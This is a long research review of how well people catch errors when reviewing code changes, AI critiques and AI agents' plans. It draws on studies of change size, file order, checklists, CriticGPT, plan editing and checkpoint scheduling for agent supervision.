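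If smaller changes make reviewers better at telling sound steps from faulty ones, reviewers might be able to catch more errors by objecting when they are less sure, though they would also raise some extra false alarms. Baum and colleagues asked for this when they told their reviewers to report anything they suspected. It would not work if smaller changes had only made reviewers more reluctant to call something a defect. That is possible here, since reviewers with the split change reported 18 defects, including false alarms, and the others reported 26.

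### First and last files

Dividing a change into parts also affects which parts a reviewer reads first. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments than files further down. This held after they controlled for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained only tests. Comments show where reviewers were active, but *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that activity is not the same as review quality.

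Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They gave 106 people a change with five files of similar length and planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, they swapped the two files. One defect was the missing discount for customers at level 2. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), and when it came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The other defect was a missing "break", a command that stops the program from continuing into the next case. It was found by 26 of 50 people when its file came first (52%) and by 24 of 56 when it came last (43%), a difference that could easily be chance.

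The researchers suggest that the two defects take different amounts of effort to find. Many programmers know the missing "break" from their own mistakes and can spot it without understanding the rest of the code. They have to read the documentation and compare it with the condition in the code to find the discount error. On average, the first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet when the researchers revealed the defects and asked whether position had made a difference, 73% of participants said it had not for the discount error.

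This is a problem for plan review, because an agent often has to gather information before it can pay, send or delete anything, so the steps that can do damage come late in the list. A display could show those steps first, as Fregnan and colleagues suggest for the most critical files. Splitting the list into separate reviews might not help, because one of them would still come last. Baum's reviewers spent 30 minutes on whichever large change came first and 21 minutes on the second, and found fewer defects in the second.

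### Checklists and guided reading

A checklist divides a review by question instead of by piece of code. Baum and colleagues later gave the three changes from their first experiment to 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India. One group reviewed as they liked, and another had an 18-item checklist that they could work through in any order. The third group had a guided version, in which the software highlighted one class or method at a time and showed only the questions that applied to it. They had to tick each item before they could go on, much as a user approves an agent's steps one by one.

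Each defect had at least one relevant item in the checklist, but the developers found very few defects. Across all three groups, they found 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in the restructuring change and 2.4% in the search feature. The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, but this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors such as stress and reviewing time. Developers who used the guided checklist took about half an hour longer over the whole experiment. The ordinary checklist gave some help with the search feature, the most complex change. The researchers suspect that strict guidance becomes a burden in long reviews because people cannot adapt it to their own way of working.

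The developers found so few defects that the experiment could hardly have detected a modest benefit from either checklist. On the same small change, reviewers in the first experiment found 59% of the defects, while these developers found 12.5%. Most of these developers did not regularly review code, and 39 had already worked for more than eight hours that day. The earlier reviewers were mostly volunteers, and many of the weaker ones dropped out before the end. Who reviews the code, and how tired they are, may well matter more than how a tool arranges the material.

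Two other papers also provide evidence against using one fixed procedure. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that checklists help with complex reviews but can make people worse at simple ones. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed reviewers whom colleagues had recommended as excellent and found that they worked opportunistically, choosing what to read next based on what they still needed to understand.

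### AI critics

If people miss half of the defects or more, an AI system could read the code first and point out problems. OpenAI tried this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The company trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, trying to choose ones that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Contractors who had not seen the bugs then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

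CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments. Some reviewers also lacked knowledge of the particular software, and some bugs were hard to find.

Both AI critics also reported many more bugs that did not exist. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also an invented one. The researchers could adjust the length of CriticGPT's critiques, but they did not know which balance between finding real bugs and avoiding invented ones would help people most.

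Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They also reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did alone. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly improved the critiques by removing false alarms, while nearly all of the improvement in detection came from the AI.

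CriticGPT also reviewed training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than that rating. Without critiques, second raters marked such answers down only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and a confident critique may have persuaded some people of a problem that wasn't there.

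The experiment used short pieces of code and GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) also used an older model, running ChatGPT-4 on 240 real pull requests. The model suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers had, but it identified only 10% of the issues they had raised. Those issues were suggestions for better code, not a complete list of defects, so 10% is not a detection rate, but it does show that the reviewers and the model identified mostly different issues. To get both sets of suggestions, a reviewer would have had to read the code herself and also check the model's long list.

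Reviewers spend time checking extra AI output even when nobody asks them to. At Meta, a tool called MetaMateCR wrote corrections in response to reviewers' comments, to save the programmer work. In a randomised trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who could see these corrections spent 5.5% longer on each change because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the team hid the corrections until reviewers clicked to see them.

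People may like AI reviews whether or not the reviews help them find more defects. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar used two versions of an AI assistant in their daily work. One version presented a finished review at the start, and the other waited for questions. Most developers preferred the first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Presenting a finished review at the start is also the arrangement most likely to steer what a person looks at, as it did when McAleese's contractors mostly edited CriticGPT's list.

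### Pull requests written by agents

AI agents now submit pull requests, and people often leave the review to other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. About 13,000, or 39%, had a recorded review. Of these, 59% were reviewed only by agents, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. People may have checked more than these figures show, since a project's maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Of the comments people left, 28% were instructions to steer the agent, not assessments of the code.

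*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more defects, or that they had to ask more often for the same correction.

Part of the difficulty may be that nobody can explain what the code is for. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects programmers' views, and many complain that AI-written code arrives without the reasoning behind it and with no author to ask. Some expect human review to become a formality because agents produce code faster than people can read it. These are only opinions, but reviewers do rely on knowing a change's purpose. In di Biase's recordings, most of the defects that people found came after they had worked out why the programmer made the change.

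An agent can explain the purpose of a change in its pull request description. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared five coding agents and found that each has its own style of description. These styles were associated with differences in how much reviewers engaged, how quickly they replied and whether they accepted the change. The agents also differ in the code they write, so the descriptions may not be the cause.

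### Where the comparison with plans breaks down

Code reviewers normally have help that someone reviewing a plan lacks. They can run a change on test data before they accept it, and if a defect gets through, the team can usually restore the previous version of the program. The woman who asked an agent to pay off her credit card can't test the payment first, and she may not get the money back. But a faulty program can delete customer records before anyone restores the old version, and an agent can sometimes try a task on a copy of a database first.

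In the experiments on change size, splitting and file order, reviewers read the code without testing it, which is roughly how a person reviews a plan. Their detection rates were mostly between 35% and 60%. Plans may be harder to check by reading because they leave more out. A reviewer can find a discount error in code by comparing the exact condition with the documentation. If an agent's plan says only "apply the correct discount", the reviewer has no condition to compare until the agent has carried out that step.

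Reversibility also affects which review mistakes do more harm. In code review, a false alarm takes up a programmer's time, while the team can often repair a missed defect later, so splitting a change would be worthwhile if it reduced false alarms without changing the detection rate. With a payment, a needless question takes a minute of the customer's time, but a missed error may lose her the money, so dividing a plan would help her little if it only reduced false alarms.

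Where the work is split also matters. Di Biase and colleagues separated two unrelated tasks, but few plans divide into unrelated parts. The amount in the agent's transfer, for example, has to match the balance it looked up two steps earlier. If a reviewer approves the two steps on separate screens, she has to remember the first figure to check the second. In Baum's first experiment, the defects that required such comparisons were the ones for which working memory mattered.

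## Editing and approving a plan before it runs: an experiment with 248 people

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied an agent's actual plans rather than substitutes such as arguments and code changes. They gave 248 people plans for everyday tasks, let about half of the participants edit them, and checked whether the agent then did the tasks correctly.

### Four groups and six tasks

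The agent used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already dated at the time. It wrote a numbered plan of main steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into one simulated action, such as a payment or a booking.

The researchers separately varied how much control participants had over planning and execution. Some participants had to accept the plan as it was, while others could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. During execution, the agent either ran on its own or stopped before every action so the participant could let it proceed, give feedback or choose a different action. Combining these options produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone did the same six tasks in random order.

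Three of the plans were sound. They were for setting alarms, booking return flights between London and Amsterdam, and arranging a trip to Japan. The other three had flaws:

- The currency plan put two transactions into one main step, although the agent could carry out only one action per main step.
- The credit card plan, for a payment much like the one in the earlier example, had no step to look up the full card number. The user had given only the last five digits.
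- The television repair plan ended with a step to send the user the booking details, but the agent had no action for that. In the run that the paper reproduces, it requested the repair a second time instead.

The researchers rated every plan, including the edited ones, on a five-point scale:

1. The plan leaves out part of the task.
2. It covers the task but breaks the format, for example by putting two actions in one main step.
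3. At least one step would lead to the wrong action.
4. The steps are right, but details such as an amount or a date are missing or wrong.
5. The plan covers the whole task and includes every necessary detail.

The currency plan started at 2, and the other two flawed plans at 3.

### Who distrusted the flawed plans

For each task, participants answered yes or no when asked if they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct result. Calibrated trust means trusting what deserves it and distrusting what doesn't. A participant's score for a plan is 1 in two cases, and 0 otherwise:

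- trust = yes and plan quality = 5
- trust = no and plan quality < 5

A second score, for the result, works the same way but depends on whether the agent completed the task correctly.

Each of the four groups averaged 50% or 51%, about what someone would score by trusting all six original plans without reading them, because three of the six are sound.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the group whose agent ran on its own, and the second is for the group that supervised the execution.

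| Task | Original quality | Distrusted the plan, among those who could not edit it | Average quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 11%, 20% | 2.3, 2.4 |
| Credit card | 3 | 21%, 11% | 2.9, 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3 | 10%, 3% | 2.7, 2.9 |
| Alarms | 5 | 6%, 3% | 4.3, 4.8 |
| Flights | 5 | 13%, 16% | 4.6, 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 19%, 19% | 4.7, 4.6 |

Participants who could not edit the plans were no more likely to distrust a flawed plan than a sound one. Averaged over the tasks, about 13% distrusted the plan, whether it was flawed or sound. The share ranged from 3% to 21% across the flawed plans and from 3% to 19% across the sound ones. The flawed plans belonged to the three tasks that a small pilot group had rated as riskier, which should have made people more careful.

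The groups that could edit had similar scores on the flawed plans (7% to 27%), but their scores don't measure whether participants noticed the flaws. A participant counts as calibrated if they repaired a plan and then trusted it, or if they left the flaw in place and distrusted the plan. Someone who damaged a sound plan and still trusted it counts as miscalibrated.

The score for calibrated trust in a plan also depends on the researchers' rating of the plan, which did not always match what happened. With no human involvement, the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time despite the plan's missing step. Trusting that plan was therefore reasonable, but it scored 0. Trusting the plan for the trip to Japan scored 1 because the plan was perfect, even though the task went wrong 94% of the time.

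Participants would not do much better if they were scored by outcome. The two tasks that nearly always failed when the agent ran alone were the currency exchange and the trip to Japan. Only 11% of that group distrusted the plan for the currency exchange, and only 19% distrusted the plan for the trip.

### When editing makes a sound plan worse

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but average plan quality fell from 3.8 to 3.6 in one editing group and to 3.7 in the other. Editing significantly improved only the currency plan, and it made the television repair plan and all three perfect plans significantly worse.

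The two editing groups began with 363 perfect plans, three for each person. The totals in the paper imply that they ended with 336, even counting the flawed plans they had fully repaired.

Many of the damaging edits were probably deletions. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, but the agent took times, dates and amounts from the sub-steps, so a line that looked redundant could contain something it needed. Deleting a step also deleted everything under it, and participants asked for an undo function. Participants may also have made a needless correction to the alarm plan, because its first heading was "Set the alarm for every day", although the line below correctly listed Monday to Friday.

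In code review, a false alarm mainly wastes time, because the programmer can explain why the code is right. A person who edits a plan acts on the false alarm directly and may turn a sound step into a wrong one. In the earlier example of 100 plans, reviewers caught 20 wrong steps and objected to 98 sound ones. If they edited all of these steps, fixing the 20 and breaking only one in five of the 98, they would add about as many errors as they removed.

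The share of tasks that the agent completed correctly shows how much the edits mattered:

| Task | No involvement | Supervised execution only | Plan editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
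| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People who edited the plan and also supervised every action achieved a success rate of 56%, not significantly different from the 54% for people who did neither. Editing without supervision had the lowest average, which makes sense because those participants could not correct mistakes they had introduced. On the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect, editing significantly reduced the success rate.

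### The currency exchange: two transactions in one step

The user in this task wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan's first main step was to log in. The second was to "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with buying euros as substep 2.1 and selling dollars as substep 2.2. The agent turned this second main step into one action. It bought the euros but never sold the dollars.

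Participants who could edit the plan could repair it with one click on the "Split step" button beside step 2.2, but only about one in nine of them ended up with both transactions. The plan's text mentions both transactions, so a reader who forgets the rule about one action per main step has no reason to object.

Supervising the execution didn't help people who hadn't been able to edit the plan. They saw a correct purchase of euros, and then the task ended without a second action to reject. They also couldn't go back and add a step. This is another case of a missing step, but here the step was in the plan and missing only from the execution.

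Participants noticed the failure much more often once they had seen what the agent did. In the two groups that could not edit, all runs of this task failed. Only 11% and 20% of these participants had distrusted the plan, but 48% and 44% distrusted the result. They misjudged few of the alarm and flight results, so they were not simply more suspicious of results in general. Still, about half of them trusted a result that was missing one of the two transactions.

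### The trip to Japan: a correct plan and the wrong itinerary

The travel request was longer. It named seven sights, a fixed date for one of them, departure and return times, and a maximum hotel price of 10,000 yen a night. The plan was to draw up itineraries, ask the user to select one, and book hotels to match. When the agent ran alone, it selected the itinerary itself, usually the first. Only the second itinerary met the request, so the agent usually booked hotels for the wrong route.

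Correcting the plan could not have prevented this, because the plan was already right and included asking the user. A person who supervised the execution could reject the choice, and supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit. That is the clearest benefit of human involvement in the experiment, but more than three quarters of the supervised runs still failed. The participants' screens showed the action as selecting "route-1", so they had to compare the itinerary with the request themselves to see that the choice was wrong.

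In the experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 runs with a perfect plan failed. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail. In nearly all the others, it did not produce a valid action at some step.

Users of newer agents also complain more about execution than about plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failures and found that 11.5% described an agent departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, while 1.8% described an unexpected or needlessly complicated plan. These figures may understate the problem with plans, since users can report only what they notice and may blame execution for a failure caused by a bad plan that looked plausible.

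### Workload and confidence

On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, people who both edited plans and supervised execution reported a higher load than people who did neither. Editing plans affected ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising execution affected ratings of effort and of how well participants felt they had done. People who did both also took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the planned half hour.

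People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and people who supervised the execution were less confident in the execution. The group that left everything to the agent was the most confident, although the agent failed at almost half of its tasks, so lower confidence was not necessarily a bad result. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were, if anything, slightly worse at judging whether a result was correct (a correlation of −0.20).

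Confidence was also a poor guide to quality in a study with a much newer model. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Those who were more willing beforehand to trust and delegate to AI were more confident in their work afterward (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid. Twenty participants may be too few to detect a modest difference in quality.

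### How much depends on this agent and these people

The strongest evidence that editing can repair a flawed plan comes from the currency exchange. That plan was flawed only because the agent allowed one action per main step. He and colleagues acknowledge that other agents can carry out several actions for one goal. Such an agent could have completed both transactions from the original plan. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether ordinary users can repair the kinds of flaws found in current agents' plans.

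The format may also have exaggerated the harm. A newer agent could take a missing date from the user's original request, so deleting a sub-step might do no damage. But as agents write better plans, more of the plans people edit will already be sound, and even a small risk of breaking one could outweigh the benefit of repairing the rare bad plan.

The participants were crowd workers who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result. Someone with their own savings at stake would probably read more carefully and would already know which trip they wanted. The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which makes editing look slightly less harmful than it was. The experiment included only one example of each flaw, so it can't show which kinds of flaws people generally miss.

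### Later studies with newer agents

The closest later studies each test part of the same question. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 spreadsheet users do one task with a plan to approve and a similar task without one. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its plans had at most seven one-sentence steps, with no technical details. Plans this short would have addressed the complaint that plans were too long.

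Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and 2 edited it directly. Yet 14 spoke positively about being able to edit it, and most preferred working with a plan. The finished spreadsheets had much the same features with or without a plan, and participants were about equally satisfied with them, but working with a plan took somewhat longer. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget, and the researchers had planted no errors, so the study measures how people use a plan and feel about it, not how many flaws they find.

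Kumar and colleagues also recorded what prompted each requirement participants gave the agent. On average, seeing the plan prompted 0.7 requirements per task, while questions the agent asked before writing the plan prompted 4.1. Asking users direct questions may therefore be a better way to catch a misunderstood goal than having them inspect a plan for mistakes.

Another approach is to ask the user questions about the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five plans for writing tasks, each with a finished draft. GPT-4o produced all the plans and drafts. Three of the plans contained one planted error each: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. One group had to identify what the AI was assuming in at least one step. A second picked the most critical step and considered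 what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

Participants judged the flawed plans less accurately than the sound ones. The group that looked for assumptions showed the least overreliance, and the "what if" group showed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who did no exercise.

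In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the four groups come out in exactly the opposite order, and accuracy is higher on the flawed plans. Such a complete reversal looks more like a mistake in how the researchers coded the answers than a real effect, but it leaves the benefit of asking about assumptions uncertain. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone.

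More powerful editing tools don't seem to solve the problem either. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research lab, who all used language models daily, to repair eight plans each. Participants could run single steps and see the results before changing the plan further. Simple tools let them edit individual steps or comment on the whole plan. More advanced tools also let them comment on a selected part, or merge and split steps automatically. Participants needed less effort with the advanced tools, but their plans were slightly worse. As the sessions went on, they increasingly accepted plausible results without checking them.

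The same paper also reports how well a language model repaired plans when given exact instructions. When a plan for an arithmetic problem was missing a step, the repaired plan gave the right answer 86% of the time if the model rewrote the whole plan, 38% if it saw the whole plan but rewrote only the selected part, and 13% if it saw and rewrote only that part. A new step often changes what the steps around it need to receive or pass on. A user who notices a missing step may therefore do better to describe the problem and have the agent rewrite the whole plan, though she then has to check that the agent hasn't changed anything else.

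## How finely to divide the work and when to stop for a check

A designer can divide an agent's work into small or large pieces and stop the agent for a check after each piece, occasionally, or only at the end. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of dividing work in which an AI model wrote and ran code to answer questions about a table of data, and people had to check the answers.

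### Steps, phases or one long answer

In a preliminary study, 15 people did such analyses with ChatGPT. Its replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and people often lost track of what it had assumed along the way. The team then built three tools with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023:

- The conversational tool solved the whole task at once, and users asked for changes in follow-up messages.
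- The phasewise tool covered the whole task in three phases: its assumptions about the data, its plan and its code. Users could edit each phase before moving on.
- The stepwise tool worked through one subgoal at a time. It showed its assumptions for that subgoal, ran the code once the user was satisfied, and only then proposed the next subgoal.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python used each tool for two tasks. The researchers altered the data so that the model always failed without help, and every task contained two known problems. For example, when asked for the best-rated Nivea products, the model overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the ratings column. Participants knew their job was to find mistakes. If they declared the result correct too early, the experimenter gave them a hint.

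| Outcome (36 attempts per tool) | Conversational | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time on solved tasks | 9.1 minutes | 11.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

People needed fewer hints as the pieces got smaller, as we would expect if smaller pieces helped, but they also left more tasks unsolved. The differences in hints and time could easily be chance, and the unsolved tasks are too few to compare. Across all three tools, people declared a result finished 31 times while a problem remained.

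Participants' impressions of the tools differed much more. They felt more in control with the stepwise and phasewise tools than with the conversational one, and found it easier to verify and correct the work, but they did not feel more successful. The reported ease may not come from dividing the work, because only these two tools let people edit the code and ask side questions about the data, and all participants did both. Every task contained errors, so the study does not show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

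Participants' comments point to drawbacks in both the phasewise and stepwise tools. The phasewise tool overwhelmed people with information significantly more than the conversational one did. But it also put a summary of each column in one place, where one participant noticed that some television dramas had the genre "Unknown". The stepwise tool let people concentrate on a few lines at a time, but four participants disliked not knowing what would come next. Participants also had to settle early steps before they could see the consequences, and if they went back to change one, they lost their edits to the steps after it. One person felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step, which is risky if the error is a missing step or a bad combination of steps.

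Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could first attempt the whole task and then let the user go through it in detail. This would suit an analysis that the user can rerun, but not a payment.

### A model of how often to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate when users should check an agent's work. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end, but checking every step had little appeal either, and one participant said they would rather do the work themselves.

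When a final result was wrong, people usually went through four stages. They looked at the result to confirm the error, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to diagnose it, told the agent how to correct the faulty step, and waited while it redid the work from there. The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one travel task, the list of actions included "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th, so a reviewer who saw only the list would have missed the error.

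The model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time, including time spent waiting for repairs. It needs five quantities:

- p<sub>k</sub>, the chance that the agent carries out step k correctly if everything before it is right
- the time to confirm whether the work is right at a checkpoint
- the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- the time to explain a correction
- the time the agent takes to redo one step

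Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [inspect steps i + 1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task if the system chooses the best checkpoints after step j, so it equals the smallest T(j, k) over all later steps k. The chance of no error is p<sub>i+1</sub> × … × p<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the first error is at step m is p<sub>i+1</sub> × … × p<sub>m−1</sub> × (1 − p<sub>m</sub>). A program starts at the last step, where a check is required, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every position.

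The model assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, that the user doesn't know the task well, and that one error makes everything after it wrong. It also assumes that a check always catches any existing error, but reviewers in the code review experiments fell far short of that.

### A worked example

In the earlier 20-step plan, each step has a 2% chance of being wrong. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step during diagnosis takes 5, and redoing a step takes 20. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent gets redone steps right and that explaining corrections takes no time.

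Checking after every step takes 200 seconds for the checks and about 10 for repairs. Checking only at the end takes 10 seconds for the check, but a third of runs contain an error by then. Averaged over all runs, the user inspects 3.3 steps and the agent redoes 3.7, which adds 91 seconds. Four checks, one after every fifth step, take 40 seconds and leave 29 seconds of repairs. The same calculation for other error rates gives these expected totals:

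| Chance of error per step | Check every step | Check every five steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 seconds | 168 seconds | 284 seconds |
| 2% | 210 seconds | 69 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 0.2% | 201 seconds | 43 seconds | 20 seconds |

As the agent improves, leaving it alone until the end becomes more efficient. That is reasonable if the only consequence of an error is having to redo the work. But an agent that makes one mistake in 500 steps can still send money to the wrong person, and the table doesn't include that loss.

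Suppose instead that the error rate is 2% and a reviewer notices only half of the errors. The benefit of frequent checks then depends on what each check shows. If it shows only the new steps, the reviewer gets one chance to notice each error, and 17% to 18% of finished runs are wrong under all three schedules. If it shows the whole result so far, the reviewer gets further chances to notice earlier errors, and the share of wrong runs is 17% with one check at the end, 8% with a check every five steps and 2% with a check after every step. These last figures are calculated as if each look were independent, but a reviewer who has overlooked a wrong date once may well overlook it again.

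### What happened when people used the model's checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end, and both versions had an error in the same position.

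The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. People spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

The savings apply to runs that contain an error, since the comparison left out the error-free trials. The researchers assumed that an agent gets each shopping step right 87.5% of the time. At that rate, about a third of eight-step runs contain no error, and intermediate checks can only lengthen those runs. The experiment also had no group that checked every step, so it doesn't show that the model's spacing is better than frequent checking.

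Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and the same share agreed that the checks reduced errors. The paper reports time and preferences but no detection rate, so this agreement shows only what participants believed.

### Letting the user choose the size of the pieces

The size of the pieces doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which a scientist and an agent share a plan. The agent proposes a list of steps, and the scientist can rewrite them and assign each one to the agent or to herself. She can run one step at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to her. She can also correct a step's output, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a search, before later steps use it.

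Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both using the same agent based on GPT-4o. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3), but their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. In Cocoa, they edited 28 of 86 steps and reassigned 15. They spent 34% of the session just inspecting output, compared with 54% in the chat, and spent more time changing it. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether people caught more errors. More editing is not evidence that they did, since the editors in *Plan-Then-Execute* often damaged sound plans.

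The researchers differed in how much they let the agent do at a time. Some ran one step at a time because an error in an early search would have wasted all the later steps. Others let the agent continue while they read what it had already produced. For brainstorming, a few wanted to see only the next step, since they couldn't know what should follow. For literature reviews, people liked having the full plan.

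Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week in their own projects and assigned more of the steps to themselves than they had in the lab. Giving a step to the user is a stricter check than asking for her approval, because she can't approve a list of papers unread if she has to choose the papers herself. Feng and colleagues suggest also giving users the risky steps, such as those involving passwords, but warn that asking for approval of each new step may lead users to approve without checking.

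### When close supervision repays its cost

In a study by He, Kim and colleagues, 13 people were asked to repair multi-agent plans. Both versions of the study's tool let people inspect and run individual steps, so the experiment can't show when supervising the process is worthwhile, even though the conference summary says it will. A direct test would need a group that saw only final answers.

The study describes how people weighed effort against control and risk. Editing a step by hand was laborious but predictable. Asking the model to rewrite the whole plan was easy, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice", since the new plan could contain new mistakes. With the more advanced tools, people made an average of 45 changes and other operations, compared with 30 otherwise, but reached a correct answer in only 64% of tasks, compared with 71%. He, Kim and colleagues conclude that such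 tools shift people's effort from writing a plan to checking it.

Their tests of planning models give another reason to be careful about dividing a plan into small pieces. Of 200 plans by GPT-3.5, 51 were faulty and the software couldn't read another 16, while GPT-5-mini produced only 5 faulty plans. Most of the faults were in the connections between steps, such as a step that expected a different input from the one it received. A reviewer who sees the steps separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Software can detect many of these mismatches, and the team recommends automatic warnings about them. The reviewer would then have more time for questions that software can't settle, such as whether the plan does what the user wanted.

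Larger pieces make these connections visible, but they also give the reviewer more to remember and let an early error spread further before anyone checks. Smaller pieces reduce both problems, but they hide the connections and interrupt the user more often. *LHAW* (2026), which studies how agents handle vague instructions, divides the burden of an interruption into the user's lost concentration, the agent's waiting time, and the user's declining trust in an agent that asks too much. Zhou's model counts only time and assumes that the user is there to answer.

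The formula in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) has separate penalties for every period in which a task remains unfinished, for notifying the person, and for the time they take to answer. Ten quick questions during a supervised session may therefore carry a smaller total penalty than one question that holds up an urgent purchase overnight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that the agent continue with any work that doesn't depend on the action awaiting approval. While the woman in the credit card example decides whether to approve the payment, the agent could look up her next bill.

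### Checks before actions that are hard to undo

Some steps can do more harm than others, so evenly spaced checks may include one after a harmless search and none before a payment. Zhou and colleagues recommend mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

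Microsoft's research prototype *Magentic-UI* (2025) asks the user for approval based on whether an action can be undone. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before uploading a file, which counts as always irreversible, but scrolls down a page without asking. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

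Deciding what counts as reversible is harder than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

1. Someone has a complete record of that state.
2. The person or agent can restore it without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Deleting a public message doesn't undo it, because people may have read it. Restoring a file from a saved copy may not be enough either. In one test, doing so removed the agent's edit but also erased a later change by someone else.

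Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help sort 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Sufi later reviewed 148 of these labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with only 75. Some of the disagreement arose because the definitions were unclear about, for example, whether to count automatic notifications to other people. A designer who relies on such labels may put checks in the wrong places.

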